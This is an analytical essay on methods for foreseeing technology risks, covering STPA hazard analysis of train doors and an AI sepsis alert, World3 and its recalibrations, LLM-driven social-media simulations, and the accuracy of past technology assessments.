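Leveson's view is hard to test because, after an accident, someone can nearly always name a missing control. Perrow's theory is also hard to test, because it gives no accident rate that a good safety record could contradict. He counted aircraft among the complex and tightly coupled systems, and fatal accidents per flight have fallen steeply since he wrote. This supports Leveson's view of how much design can achieve, although Perrow never said that improvement was impossible.

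A recent railway study supports Perrow on one point and Leveson on another. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2026) compares a high-speed train with and without a conductor who can intervene in an emergency. The conductor provides a backup, but also creates doubt about whether the conductor or the control-room operator should act. Perrow would have expected the added safeguard to bring a new risk, and the analysts found that risk on paper, as Leveson would have hoped.

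### STPA on a train door

Leveson and her colleagues based a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on this view of accidents. Thomas demonstrates it on a computer that opens and closes a train's doors.

The analyst first lists the losses to prevent. In this case, a passenger could fall out of the train, be hit by a door or be trapped in an emergency. The analyst then lists the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions:

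- The doors close on someone in the doorway.
- The doors open while the train is moving or away from a platform.
- People cannot get out in an emergency.

The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Commands go down the diagram and feedback comes back up. The door controller sends commands to a motor that moves the door, and sensors report the door's position and whether anyone is in the way. The controller also receives signals showing whether the train is moving, whether it is at a platform and whether there is an emergency. The controller's stored representation of these conditions is its process model. A human controller's process model is their understanding of the situation.

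In the third step, the analyst takes each command and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe:

| Kind of unsafe control action | Open command | Close command |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | Doors stay shut during an evacuation, or do not reopen when someone is caught | Doors are still open when the train leaves |
| Given when unsafe | Doors open on a moving train | Doors close on a passenger, or during an evacuation |
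| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | Doors open too late in an emergency | Doors start to close before passengers have finished boarding |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Doors open only partway in an emergency | Doors stop before they are fully closed |

Leveson and Thomas call the four categories provably complete, meaning that every unsafe command belongs to one of them. An analyst can still overlook situations, so Thomas works through them systematically. In the version of the example in *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, the process model has four variables with three possible values each, including "unknown", and a fifth with four. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 324 combinations. Many of these can share a table row because, for instance, if the train is moving, it does not matter whether it is beside a platform.

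Finally, the analyst looks for scenarios that would lead to each unsafe action. The controller might close the doors on a passenger because its process model wrongly shows a clear doorway. The model may be wrong because a sensor failed, its signal arrived late, or the designers never provided a sensor. The analyst also considers cases in which the controller gives the right command but the door does not respond correctly.

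Suppose the specification says that the doors must open only when the train is stopped at a platform. This rule prevents passengers from stepping out onto the track, but it traps them if the train stops in a tunnel and a carriage fills with smoke. The sensors and the controller both work correctly in this case: the sensors report that there is no platform, so the controller keeps the doors shut. A component analysis would find nothing wrong, because no component has failed. The problem appears in the STPA table, in the row for a command not given during an evacuation. The designers could then add an exception for emergencies when the train is stationary.

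In some situations, both giving a command and withholding it can be hazardous. If a fire breaks out on a moving train, opening the doors could let people fall, but keeping them shut could trap people with the fire. Thomas turns this into a formal check. The rules must forbid a command in any situation where giving it causes a hazard, and require it where withholding it causes one. When both apply to the same situation, no set of rules for the door controller can be safe. A computer can flag the conflict for the engineers, who then have to solve it elsewhere in the design, for example by letting passengers escape into the next carriage.

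*Safety Analysis and Design Improvement* (2025) applies STPA to plans for semi-automated trains on Japan's Tokaido Shinkansen line. One hazard in the analysis is that a train departs with an undetected passenger between the train doors and the platform doors. Someone could be standing in the gap even when both sets of doors are closed and working properly.

Not every problem with the doors is a hazard. If they stay shut at an ordinary stop, passengers miss their station but nobody gets hurt, so Thomas marks this case as safe. It would be hazardous if the railway counted inconvenience as a loss.

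### Comparisons with the older methods

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes of accidents that the older methods found, and many more. They add that it took much less time and money. Two independent studies had less favourable results.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used three safety analysis methods, after two hours of training in each, and applied each method to a different system. The systems were a train-door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The groups then listed the software safety requirements they had found.

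| Method | Average share of all requirements found | Average share of requirement types found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

The paper reports only these shares, not the number of requirements behind them. The shares in the first column add up to 100 per cent, as they would if the total were the three lists added together. They therefore show which list was longest, but not how much of the full set of requirements any group found. Each average is also based on only three lists, one per system, although the differences between the methods were statistically significant.

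STPA's lead over FMEA shrinks after adjusting for time. The STPA groups produced about 36 per cent more requirements but worked 23 per cent longer, so they produced only about 10 per cent more per minute. They also used nearly all of the two hours allowed for each session. With more time they might have found more, but the gap in working time might also have grown. Either way, the result contradicts the handbook's claim about speed, at least for beginners. Experienced analysts may well work faster.

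The comparison of requirement types may be biased. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner based their categories partly on Leveson's own classification of control flaws, and these categories may have favoured a method designed to find such flaws.

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) compares the two methods on a car system that warns of a collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. One researcher had analysed the system with STPA for an earlier study, and another then used FMEA without seeing the results. Both spent about the same amount of time. The STPA analysis found 22 hazards and the FMEA analysis found 21, for a total of 30 different hazards after the researchers matched the lists.

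Their matching table shows 11 hazards that only the STPA analyst found and 8 that only the FMEA analyst found, so STPA did not find everything that FMEA found. The paper's text gives 9 instead of 11, apparently because two of the STPA hazards each matched two from the FMEA list. The study appeared online three months before the handbook.

One hazard missing from the STPA list was a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking. The FMEA analyst scored each hazard from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplied the scores. This failure scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80, and no other hazard scored higher. However, the STPA analyst described causes in more detail, especially delayed or missing signals. Among the hazards that only one method found, all those arising from interactions between components were on the STPA list. Sulaman and colleagues concluded that the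 methods complement each other.

They also observe that people who helped develop STPA carried out the earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA. Some of those comparisons were with weak analyses. In 2014, Leveson and colleagues used STPA to reanalyse the aircraft-brake example from the aviation industry's safety guidelines and found hazards that the original analysis had missed. An example written to teach a procedure may well be less thorough than the analysis of a real aircraft.

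In *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, a post to a mailing list for safety specialists, Ladkin (2014) considers reworking an example a normal way to compare methods but warns against generalising from it. Engineers have published many improvements to the older methods, each of which does better on some chosen example. Ladkin's own group added a simple causal analysis to a well-known fault tree for a pressure tank and obtained what he regards as a more complete tree than Leveson's. The computer scientist Daniel Jackson also found problems that STPA had missed in an example from Leveson's book, and a member of Ladkin's group then found others that Jackson had missed.

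Ladkin nevertheless agrees with Leveson that the older methods, as engineers usually practise them, overlook serious hazards. He disagrees about the remedy because he thinks adding a completeness check to a fault tree or an FMEA would help a great deal. Engineers could make that change without learning a new theory of accidents.

### An AI warning system for newborn babies

Unlike a train door, an AI program may have no agreed definition of safe behaviour, and its developers may keep changing it after release. Rismani and colleagues adapted STPA to such cases in a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), first published in 2024. They developed it through three case studies. One concerns a program under development in the Netherlands to predict late-onset sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in premature babies. The program alerts doctors before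 they suspect the illness, so they can test sooner.

The losses in the first step include physical harm to a baby, but also wasted time, damage to a doctor's reputation and loss of patients' privacy. Rismani and colleagues then divide the system into collecting data, building the model and using the alerts in the hospital. This lets them include decisions made long before the hospital uses the program on a patient.

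In the diagram for data collection, the controllers of the dataset are people, including the hospital's database manager. An unsafe action at this stage would be choosing the wrong clinical measurements to train the model on. The model could then mislead doctors even if its software ran perfectly.

Officially, the hospital's program gives advice and the doctor decides. But if the hospital requires doctors to follow the alerts, the program in effect controls the doctors. Analysts using PHASE therefore draw the diagram according to how people actually use a program, even if its official role is different.

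The four kinds of unsafe action apply to the alerts as well. A missing alert could delay treatment, and a false one could lead to needless tests. An alert that arrives after the doctor suspects sepsis is useless, however accurate it is. In one scenario behind such problems, a doctor does not understand what triggered the alert and orders the wrong test. PHASE adds scenarios in which the program or its use changes faster than the safeguards. For example, a hospital might start using the program for full-term babies, although the developers had tested it only on premature ones.

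This case shows that STPA can be applied to an AI system, but not that it works better than the alternatives. The lead author carried out all three analyses, the co-authors reviewed them, and nobody analysed the same programs with another method. The sepsis program is also a fairly simple statistical model, so many of its hazards would arise with any medical test that doctors might misread.

More recently, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) extended the approach to the companies that build the most advanced AI. It found that no one is named in the companies' published frameworks as responsible for setting access policy, assessing catastrophic risks, pausing a deployment or reporting incidents, although the companies may have assigned these duties internally.

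### Hazards listed and accidents prevented

None of these comparisons measured whether a product had fewer accidents once it was in use. A longer list of hazards helps only if it includes something the designers would otherwise have missed and they act on it. A count of requirements gives equal weight to "The doors must not open while the train is moving", which Thomas calls fairly obvious, and to a rule about the gap between the train and the platform doors.

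STPA does not estimate how likely each hazard is. Thomas defends this for flaws in software and requirements, arguing that engineers who know about a flaw should fix it instead of guessing its probability. But a company with hundreds of possible fixes still has to decide which to make first. It can rank them by the severity of the losses they would prevent, and use a fault tree where it has good data on how often parts break.

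Sulaman and colleagues think it highly likely that two analysts starting from the same information would get different results. Each method in their study had only one analyst, so some of the differences they found between methods may be due to the analysts.

The overlap between their two lists gives a rough idea of how many hazards both analysts missed. If each pair of FMEA hazards that matches a single STPA hazard is counted as one, the FMEA list falls from 21 to 19. This list contains 11 of the 22 STPA hazards, or half. If it also contained half of all the hazards in the braking system, there were 38 in total, and 8 were on neither list. The calculation assumes the two analysts found hazards independently, but some hazards are easy for everyone to spot, so the real number missed is probably higher.

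A better test would use products that have already had accidents. Experienced teams would receive the original designs and equal time, without being told what went wrong. The researchers would then count how many of the accidents each team foresaw. Leveson and Thomas report that in some such cases only STPA revealed the cause, but their handbook does not give the number of cases or say how skilled the competing analysts were. The researchers should also include similar products that never had an accident, to count how many of the listed hazards would have cost money to fix without preventing any harm.

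## Simulating a technology and its users: two models tested

An analyst can build a simulation to estimate how much harm hazards would cause and how soon, which a list of hazards does not show. Forrester, for example, simulated General Electric's orders and hiring by hand.

Two kinds of model are common in studies of technology and society. System dynamics models track totals, such as the number of people who use an app, while agent-based models track each user. For decades, researchers have compared one system dynamics model, World3, with real data. The agent-based model discussed here is newer and simulates a small social media platform on which a language model plays every user.

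### Totals or individuals

To build a system dynamics model, the modeller chooses the stocks, writes an equation for each flow and sets the numbers in the equations from data or judgement. The computer then updates every stock at each time step. For an app in a town of 100 people, one stock and one flow might be enough:

new users per month = 0.5 × users × (non-users ÷ 100)

With 2 users, about one person joins in the first month. Growth speeds up as users recruit others, then slows as the town runs out of non-users.

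An agent-based modeller instead gives each person characteristics and rules, decides who can influence whom, and lets the computer apply the rules. Suppose the 100 people live around a ring road, and each is friends with the two nearest people on each side. A person joins once two friends have joined. If the first two users are next-door neighbours, the person on each side of them has two friends with the app. Two people then join every month, so the whole town has the app after 49 months. If the first two users live on opposite sides of the ring, nobody has two friends with the app, so it never spreads.

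The equation cannot distinguish these two cases because it contains only the number of users. Agent-based models therefore suit questions about networks and differences between people. System dynamics suits questions about slow accumulation and long delays, where individual differences matter less. Its models also run fast enough to repeat thousands of times.

The extra detail in an agent-based model requires extra assumptions, and several sets of rules can produce the same overall pattern. In the early 1970s the economist Thomas Schelling simulated residents who moved when too few of their neighbours were like them, and the neighbourhoods segregated. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) point out in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* that such a model gives a sufficient explanation but not a necessary one. American cities also had discriminatory lending, which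 both Schelling's model and Forrester's model of a city leave out.

### Three tests of a model

The easiest way to test a model is to check whether it reproduces past data. This test is weak when the modeller has adjusted the model to fit those same data, because a model with enough adjustable parameters can fit almost anything.

*Economic World Model* (2026) shows how much the gains from fitting a model to data can shrink on new runs and later years. Its developers adjusted a simulated economy to match data for 2015 to 2019. This cut the error by 45 per cent on the simulated runs used to choose the settings, by 33 per cent on fresh runs of the same years, and by only 17 per cent on 2020 to 2025. The later years included a pandemic, so they were harder to predict with any settings, but the comparison is fair because the unadjusted model was tested on them too.

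A second test is to change the uncertain assumptions and see whether the conclusion still holds. The modeller can vary a number, an equation or, in an agent-based model, the order in which people act. A conclusion that passes this test depends less on guesswork, but a model that omits something important can give the same wrong answer under every setting.

The hardest test of a model is to predict data that nobody used to build it. How accurate the prediction has to be depends on its purpose. Someone who only wants to know whether the app will spread can tolerate a larger error than someone ordering servers for it.

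### World3 and its scenarios

The Club of Rome, an international group concerned with long-term global problems, commissioned the study that became *The Limits to Growth*. Meadows and her colleagues at MIT built the World3 model for the study. World3 covers 1900 to 2100 and links five sectors: population, industrial capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution. It treats the world as a single unit with no separate countries, so food per person is a world average. It also combines resources such as oil and copper into a single stock.

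Two reinforcing loops drive growth. More people have more children, who become parents 15 to 30 years later, and more factories produce more output, some of which goes into building more factories. Limited farmland, resource depletion and pollution work against this growth, often after a long delay.

In World3, resource depletion can start a decline. Extraction takes 5 per cent of industrial capital until nearly half the original stock of resources is gone. The share then rises steeply, reaching 60 per cent when a quarter of the stock remains. That leaves 40 per cent of capital for everything else, down from 95. Factories wear out faster than the economy replaces them, farms lose machines and fertiliser, and the death rate rises. Meadows's team called this pattern overshoot and collapse.

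The 1972 book presents twelve scenarios, including these four:

| Scenario | Assumptions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Standard run, or business as usual | Relationships stay as they were from 1900 to 1970 | Collapse around the middle of the 21st century, mainly from resource depletion |
| Doubled resources | Twice the original stock of resources | Collapse from pollution |
| Comprehensive technology | Almost unlimited resources, 75 per cent recycling, a quarter of the pollution per unit of output, doubled crop yields and birth control everywhere | Collapse later in the century |
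| Stabilised world | Similar technology, plus two-child families, limits on industrial growth and more spending on health and education | No collapse |

World3 contains no specific technologies. The modeller represents progress by changing a number, such as the pollution from each unit of output, and in the 1972 runs this change comes from outside the model. The result depends on how the number is changed. If output grows by 4 per cent a year, it quadruples in about 35 years, which is enough to cancel a one-time 75 per cent cut in pollution per unit. If pollution per unit instead fell by 5 per cent every year, total pollution would decline despite that growth.

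Real technologies have followed both paths. In Los Angeles, exhaust pollution per litre of fuel fell by roughly 9 per cent a year for half a century, much faster than fuel use rose. Carbon emitted per unit of world economic output has also fallen for more than a century, but too slowly to stop total emissions from rising.

In later versions of World3, technology responds to problems inside the model and uses up capital. The comprehensive technology scenario from 2004 ends in a moderate decline because the technology becomes increasingly expensive.

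### The collapse that nobody forecast for 2000

*The Limits to Growth* did not predict collapse before 2000, although many people believe that it did and that events refuted it. Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, found that the world economy is still growing in 2000 in every scenario in the book. The book also described its curves as indications of the system's tendencies, not as forecasts for particular years.

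Turner traces some of the confusion to a 1972 review in the *New York Times*. The three reviewers attributed to the book a statement that reserves of vital materials would run out within 40 years, although the book had credited it to the US Bureau of Mines. Later critics quoted a column of figures for known reserves and ignored the next column, which allowed for larger reserves and gave longer lifetimes. Even the United Nations Environment Programme wrote in 2002 that the book had concluded the world would collapse by 2000.

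Another supposed refutation is a bet that the ecologist Paul Ehrlich lost to the economist Julian Simon over the prices of five commodities between 1980 and 1990. Ehrlich did not work on World3, which has no individual commodities or prices.

### What the data match

Turner compared three of the 1972 scenarios with data for 1970 to 2000. Earlier data would have been a poor test, because Meadows's team had used them to set up the model. For each variable, Turner divided the typical gap between model and data by the average of the data. In the standard run, the result was below 20 per cent for every variable except the death rate. The other two scenarios fitted less well, mostly because they overestimated food, goods and services per person.

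Some of these matches are weaker than they look. The standard run gets population right because its birth and death rates are both too high, and the errors cancel out. Turner estimates that 76 to 91 per cent of the original stock of fossil fuels was left in 2000, which fits all three scenarios. Turner argues that a serious flaw in one sector would have caused errors in the others, and calls the overall fit considerable but not complete confirmation.

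Branderhorst (2020), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, repeated the exercise with data available in 2019 and four scenarios from the 2004 version. The study appeared in a journal in 2021 under the name Gaya Herrington. For each of ten variables, Branderhorst counted which scenario came closest, and counted every scenario involved in a tie:

| Scenario | Times closest to the data |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive technology | 7 |
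| Doubled resources | 6 |
| Business as usual | 4 |
| Stabilised world | 3 |

Branderhorst had expected business as usual to fit the data best. Of the two leading scenarios, one ends in a moderate decline and the other in a sharp collapse, but they hardly diverge before 2020, so the data could not distinguish them. All four scenarios also matched trends less well than levels. For food per person, death rates and humanity's ecological footprint, every scenario missed the latest rate of change by more than 100 per cent.

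In 2023 Nebel, Kling and colleagues went further in *Recalibration of limits to growth* and adjusted the model itself. They used a computer to vary 35 of its numbers repeatedly to fit about 50 years of data, which reduced the overall error by 18 per cent compared with the business-as-usual scenario. The adjusted model still showed overshoot and collapse caused by resource depletion, with a decline starting between 2024 and 2030. Most peaks were higher. Food and population peaked a few years later, pollution about 50 years later, and industry slightly earlier.

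The fit improved on average but worsened for food, resources and human welfare. Some of the new settings are also hard to believe. The share of people in the labour force rose to 102 per cent, and the delay before pollution does harm rose from 20 years to more than 110. These values seem to compensate for errors elsewhere in the model. Nebel and colleagues also had to use rough substitutes for some of the data, such as carbon dioxide for all lasting pollution.

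*A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* (Warm, 2026) tested the recalibrated model against new data. The model predicted that industrial output would slump by 2025 at the latest, but world vehicle production, Warm's stand-in for industrial output, did not slump. Warm suspects that the pandemic had distorted the data used for the recalibration, and raised the model's initial stock of resources from 1.3 to 1.55 trillion tonnes. This moved the predicted industrial peak to about the present.

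Warm's analysis is a blog post that relies on one product, but the missing slump is still evidence against the dates in the recalibration. It is weaker evidence about the general pattern. Warm acknowledges that three different values for the resource stock fit the vehicle data, and that production in 2026 to 2028 should help to choose between them. However, if modellers add resources each time a predicted slump doesn't happen, no missed date can ever count against World3. They could avoid this by committing to the model's settings now and publishing a range of years for the peak.

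*50 years after the Limits to Growth report*, the Catalan research institute ICREA's summary of a 2025 literature review, describes growing evidence that endless growth is incompatible with the planet's wellbeing. Broader reviews like this do not establish whether the timing and shape of World3's curves are right.

### Why a fit during growth cannot confirm the decline

The parts of World3 that cause the decline have had almost no effect in the years for which there are data. Even by Turner's lower estimate, about three-quarters of the fossil fuels remained in 2000, so the model's extraction costs had not yet begun to climb. Pollution was two or three times its 1970 level, and in World3 it must reach 40 times that level to shorten lives by 10 per cent. A version of the model without these two effects would have produced almost the same curves up to 2000.

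The size of the resource stock is equally hard to infer from a period of growth. If resource use grows by 4 per cent a year, the total ever used doubles about every 18 years, so doubling the original stock delays each stage of depletion by only about 18 years. World3 behaves much like this. In 1970s runs that Warm cites, doubling the resources moved the industrial peak from about 2018 to about 2035. As the model's defenders say, large changes in the stock therefore do not prevent the collapse, but this holds only while consumption keeps growing at a similar rate. If people switched to solar power or used resources more slowly, the same stock could last much longer.

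Nebel and colleagues add that their version is valid only while the curves are rising. Many of its equations describe how people and economies behave, and a collapse would probably change that behaviour. World3 keeps these equations fixed, so the steep decline on its graphs is much less reliable than the growth before it.

### Nordhaus, the Sussex group and prices

The economist William Nordhaus objected in 1973 that no relationship in World3 came from actual data. Forrester and two colleagues replied that historical data had informed the model's numbers, though nobody had estimated them with economists' statistical methods. They also said that Nordhaus had judged equations in isolation and ignored the feedback between them. Their reply answers the claim that World3 used no data at all, but numbers can be plausible without the relationships having been measured. For example, nobody in 1972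 could have measured what share of the world's capital would be needed for extraction once three-quarters of its resources were gone.

A group at the University of Sussex published a technical review in the same year and found the model inadequate. They thought it underestimated people's ability to invent solutions. Branderhorst, who defends World3, replies that the group judged it by the standards of linear modelling, and that even the scenarios with very optimistic assumptions about technology ended in decline. But those scenarios do not refute the criticism, because the 1972 runs introduced large improvements once instead of letting them continue year after year.

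Other economists, including Carl Kaysen and Robert Solow, criticised the model for lacking a price mechanism. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, and firms look for substitutes. Solow also expected the public to demand higher taxes on scarce resources. Branderhorst points out that this has not happened, and that fossil fuel subsidies amount to 6.5 per cent of world output by one estimate. This answers the point about taxes well, but not the point about prices, which can encourage substitution without any tax. The economists' argument is weaker for pollution, because polluters often pay nothing for the damage they cause.

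In the later 1970s, researchers showed that small changes to some of World3's numbers could alter its path considerably. Turner repeated these changes in 2013 and confirmed the sensitivity, but the runs still ended in overshoot and collapse. World3 thus holds up fairly well to changes in its numbers, though less well to criticism of its structure.

### Five hundred simulated users

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, simulated a platform with 500 users. Each user had a profile based on an American election survey, with details such as age, income, party and interests. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, generated each user's actions from the profile. At each of 10,000 steps, the program picked a user at random, who could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow another user.

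Each timeline contained ten posts. Five came from accounts the user followed, and five came from other accounts, with a preference for posts that many users had already reposted. Larooij and Törnberg ran the simulation five times and used three measures:

- The E–I index is the number of follows between political groups minus the number within them, divided by all follows. It averaged −0.84, which means that about 92 per cent of follows were within a group. This preference for similar people is called homophily.
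- The Gini index measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same number of followers, to almost 1, when one user has them all. If a tenth of users shared all the followers equally, it would be 0.9. It averaged 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts.
- The correlation between how partisan users were and how many followers they had averaged 0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1. This is weak, accounting for about 1 per cent of the variation in follower numbers, and in one of the five runs it was only 0.01.

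Nobody had told the simulated users to favour their own party or to concentrate on a few stars, so both patterns are emergent. Larooij and Törnberg then tried six changes, each in a more extreme form than a real company would be likely to accept:

| Change to the platform | Followers of the most popular user | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | |
| Show strangers' posts newest first | 56 | Gini index down to 0.51 for followers and 0.73 for reposts, but a stronger link between extremity and influence |
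| Favour posts with few reposts | 132 | Somewhat less inequality, no measurable effect on homophily |
| Favour posts from the other party | 188 | Little change |
| Favour empathetic and well-reasoned posts | 168 | Follows within a group down from 92 to 87 per cent, a weaker link between extremity and influence, slightly more inequality |
| Hide follower and repost counts | 190 | A little more following and reposting |
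| Hide biographies | 192 | Little change |

The chronological feed reduced inequality because it broke a reinforcing loop in which popular posts became more visible and therefore more popular. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may have gained influence because they stood out more against ordinary ones, but did not test this explanation.

They conclude that the problems can arise without recommendation algorithms, and may come from the way people repost and follow. Their evidence supports this for homophily, which persisted when the feed became chronological, but not for inequality, much of which came from how the platform ranked posts. In the original platform, half of every timeline came from strangers' posts, with a preference for widely shared ones, which is a simple form of ranking by engagement. Removing that preference cut the Gini index from 0.83 to 0.51. This is like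 going from a platform where a sixth of the users share all the followers equally to one where half of them do.

Even so, the simulation can change the feed for everyone at once, unlike the field experiments on Facebook and X. It also suggests a side effect that regulators could check for when a platform introduces a chronological feed, namely that the most partisan accounts gain followers relative to the rest.

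### When a language model plays the people

Larooij and Törnberg present their findings as a starting point rather than firm conclusions. They ran the original platform with two other language models and saw the same broad patterns, but report the six changes only for GPT-4o-mini. Each run took several hours, which limited how many assumptions they could vary. They did not try to match the exact numbers of any real platform or model whether users would enjoy the new feeds or leave. They nevertheless treat the measured effects as upper limits on what real changes could achieve, which would follow only if real people responded no more strongly than the simulated ones.

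A language model also creates a problem that older agent-based models did not have. Its training text may include thousands of articles about echo chambers, so a simulated user may follow members of the same party because the model has learned that people do this online. In their review, Larooij and Törnberg warn that language models can reproduce known results in this way and tend to exaggerate the traits of social groups. Stereotyped Republicans and Democrats would produce more homophily than real ones.

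Their review covers 35 simulations with language models. Most often, in 14 of them, validation consisted mainly of observing that the results resembled a well-known social pattern, without measuring how closely. Twelve relied mainly on the judgement of people or of another language model. Their social media study uses the first method, so their own criticism applies to it.

Specialists in agent-based modelling share some of these concerns. In *Invasion of the Mind Snatchers*, Verhagen, Wijermans and colleagues (2025) discuss both their worries about language models and how the models might be used productively. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) lists a lack of variety in behaviour among the known concerns. Variety matters when an outcome depends on unusual people. If every simulated resident of the ring road would join only once two friends had, the model would leave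 out the few enthusiasts in a real town who would join first and start the spread.

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, measured how much simulation results depend on presentation. Two simulated players repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or to exploit each other. Each player's description was written as either a paragraph or a list, with the same meaning. Switching from paragraph to list lowered the cooperation rate by 76 percentage points with gpt-5.2. A comparable change of format shifted the rate by about 77 points with claude-haiku-4-5, 36 with gemini-2.5-flash and only 1 with deepseek-v3.2, so a researcher who tested only deepseek-v3.2 would have thought the format harmless.

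Ye and colleagues also simulated 100 social media users with fixed opinions on AI regulation. Lengthening the feed from 5 to 10 posts raised the share of interactions between like-minded users from 54 to 57 per cent, while changing how much the users remembered made no significant difference. A slightly more mixed starting network lowered the share to 46 per cent, so most interactions were between users who disagreed. This sensitivity to the starting network is reasonable, since real networks also differ in how mixed they are, but it means that a finding about echo chambers may hold only for certain networks.

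Ye and colleagues propose matching the amount of checking to the strength of the claim. Someone looking for ideas needs only a few variations, but someone recommending a policy should vary the wording, the network and the language model. They accept the objection that every scientific method is sensitive to some of the researchers' choices, but answer that other fields have developed routine checks for this, whereas simulations with language models have few.

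Modellers can also give language models a smaller role. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates AI companies, their customers, investors and a regulator, all responding to benchmarks, the standard tests that rank AI models. Language models make decisions for organisations, such as how to divide a budget, while fixed rules govern the market and the customers. The simulation can also run on rules alone, which allows many more runs. Keeping a benchmark's questions and weighting secret usually brought its scores closer to what customers experienced, but on a few benchmarks it widened the gap.

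Dave and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, not a prediction. A benchmark's operator could test it by keeping the questions secret for one randomly chosen group of tasks, publishing them for another, and comparing the scores with customers' ratings a year later.

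## How well past assessments foresaw the effects of technology

Governments commission technology assessments to predict a technology's effects, and rarely rely on a simulation alone. These assessments may combine models with hazard analyses, statistics and interviews. The practice is more than fifty years old, so researchers can now compare many early forecasts with what happened.

### From scoping to policy options

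In 1971 the MITRE Corporation, an American research organisation, drew up a seven-step procedure for the White House. For a plan to deliver parcels by drone in one town, the steps would look like this:

1. Define the task: how many years ahead to look, and whose interests to include.
2. Describe the technology and its rivals. A drone carries one parcel and a van carries 100.
3. State assumptions about society, such as future wages and how many people will work from home.
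4. List what may change, including noise, traffic, shops, privacy and drivers' jobs.
5. Make a first estimate of the effects.
6. List what the government could do, such as nothing, a limit on flights or a landing fee.
7. Estimate the effects again under each option.

Indirect effects are the hardest to estimate. Suppose a town receives 1,000 parcels a day in ten vans. If drones carry 300 of them, seven vans are enough, and residents hear 300 flights a day. But if fast delivery leads people to order another 400 small items a day by drone, residents hear 700 flights. Local shops lose those 400 sales, and if some close, people order still more. A limit of 300 flights a day would hold down the noise, but firms would probably charge more for each flight.

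Assessors often present the options without recommending one, because the choice between quiet streets and quick deliveries depends on values as well as facts.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress created its Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, and it started work in 1974. Its first director was Emilio Daddario, a former congressman who had promoted the idea since the 1960s. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, decided which studies to approve. Staff worked with a panel of experts and interested parties on each study and sent drafts to outside reviewers. The Office published about 750 reports.

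Some past assessments influenced legislation. In 1985 the US Office of Technology Assessment reported that the law gave email little protection from surveillance, and Congress extended the federal wiretapping law to email the following year.

Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 and wanted to show that they would cut Congress's own spending. The Office of Technology Assessment cost about $22 million a year, and critics said that its reports took too long and duplicated work done elsewhere. Congress stopped funding it, and it closed in September 1995.

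The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, later took over part of the work. It ran a pilot assessment in 2002, formed a science and technology team in 2019, and assessed generative AI's environmental and human effects in 2025. In Europe, the British and German parliaments have technology assessment offices, the European Parliament has a panel of its members, and the Rathenau Institute and TA-SWISS do similar work in the Netherlands and Switzerland.

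Many of the American Office's reports set out options instead of forecasts, so nobody can judge them right or wrong. But two of its energy reports from the early 1980s made claims about the year 2000 that we can check against national statistics. Choosing reports because their claims can be checked avoids favouring those that proved right, but two reports are far too few to give a success rate.

*Energy from Biological Processes* (1980) foresaw a side effect of making fuel from crops but overestimated how fast bioenergy would spread. It estimated that wood, crops and waste could supply 4 to 6 quadrillion British thermal units (quads) a year by 2000 with weak government support, and 12 to 17 quads with strong support. The actual figure was about 3 quads. A collapse in oil prices in 1986 had made alternatives less attractive. The report also warned that making fuel from grain could raise food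 prices. Ethanol production remained small until the 2000s, when Congress required fuel companies to use more of it. Tyler Lark and colleagues estimated in 2022 that this requirement had raised maize prices by about 30 per cent.

*Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984) concluded that American nuclear power was unlikely to expand before 2000 beyond the reactors already under construction, unless technology, management and public acceptance changed significantly. This forecast was correct but fairly safe, because utilities had stopped ordering reactors years earlier. Still, the assessors considered investors, regulators, utility managers and the public, as well as the reactors, when explaining the decline.

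### Forecasts of technologies and forecasts of effects

Larger collections of forecasts give a better idea of how often people are right. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions by Americans with what had happened since. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular field was unrelated to it.

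The effects of a technology are hard to predict partly because they depend on how it interacts with everything already in use. Andrew Odlyzko's essay *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* gives the example of railways, which both supporters and opponents expected to replace horses. Trains carried goods cheaply between stations, but horses had to bring the goods to the station. As railways helped the economy grow, horses had more to carry, and their number in Britain did not peak until 1905. Similarly, Odlyzko writes that people have long expected telecommunications to reduce travel, but the two have grown together.

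Forecasters sometimes foresee an effect but expect it to come from the wrong technology. In 1982 the Institute for the Future, an American research group, studied teletext and videotex, two early systems for displaying text from a distant computer on a home screen. It expected 40 per cent of American households to have two-way videotex by the end of the century. Videotex failed, but by August 2000 about 41 per cent of households had internet access. The institute also foresaw that home computer links would blur the line between work and home, one of several projections that the Pew Research Center later described as familiar.

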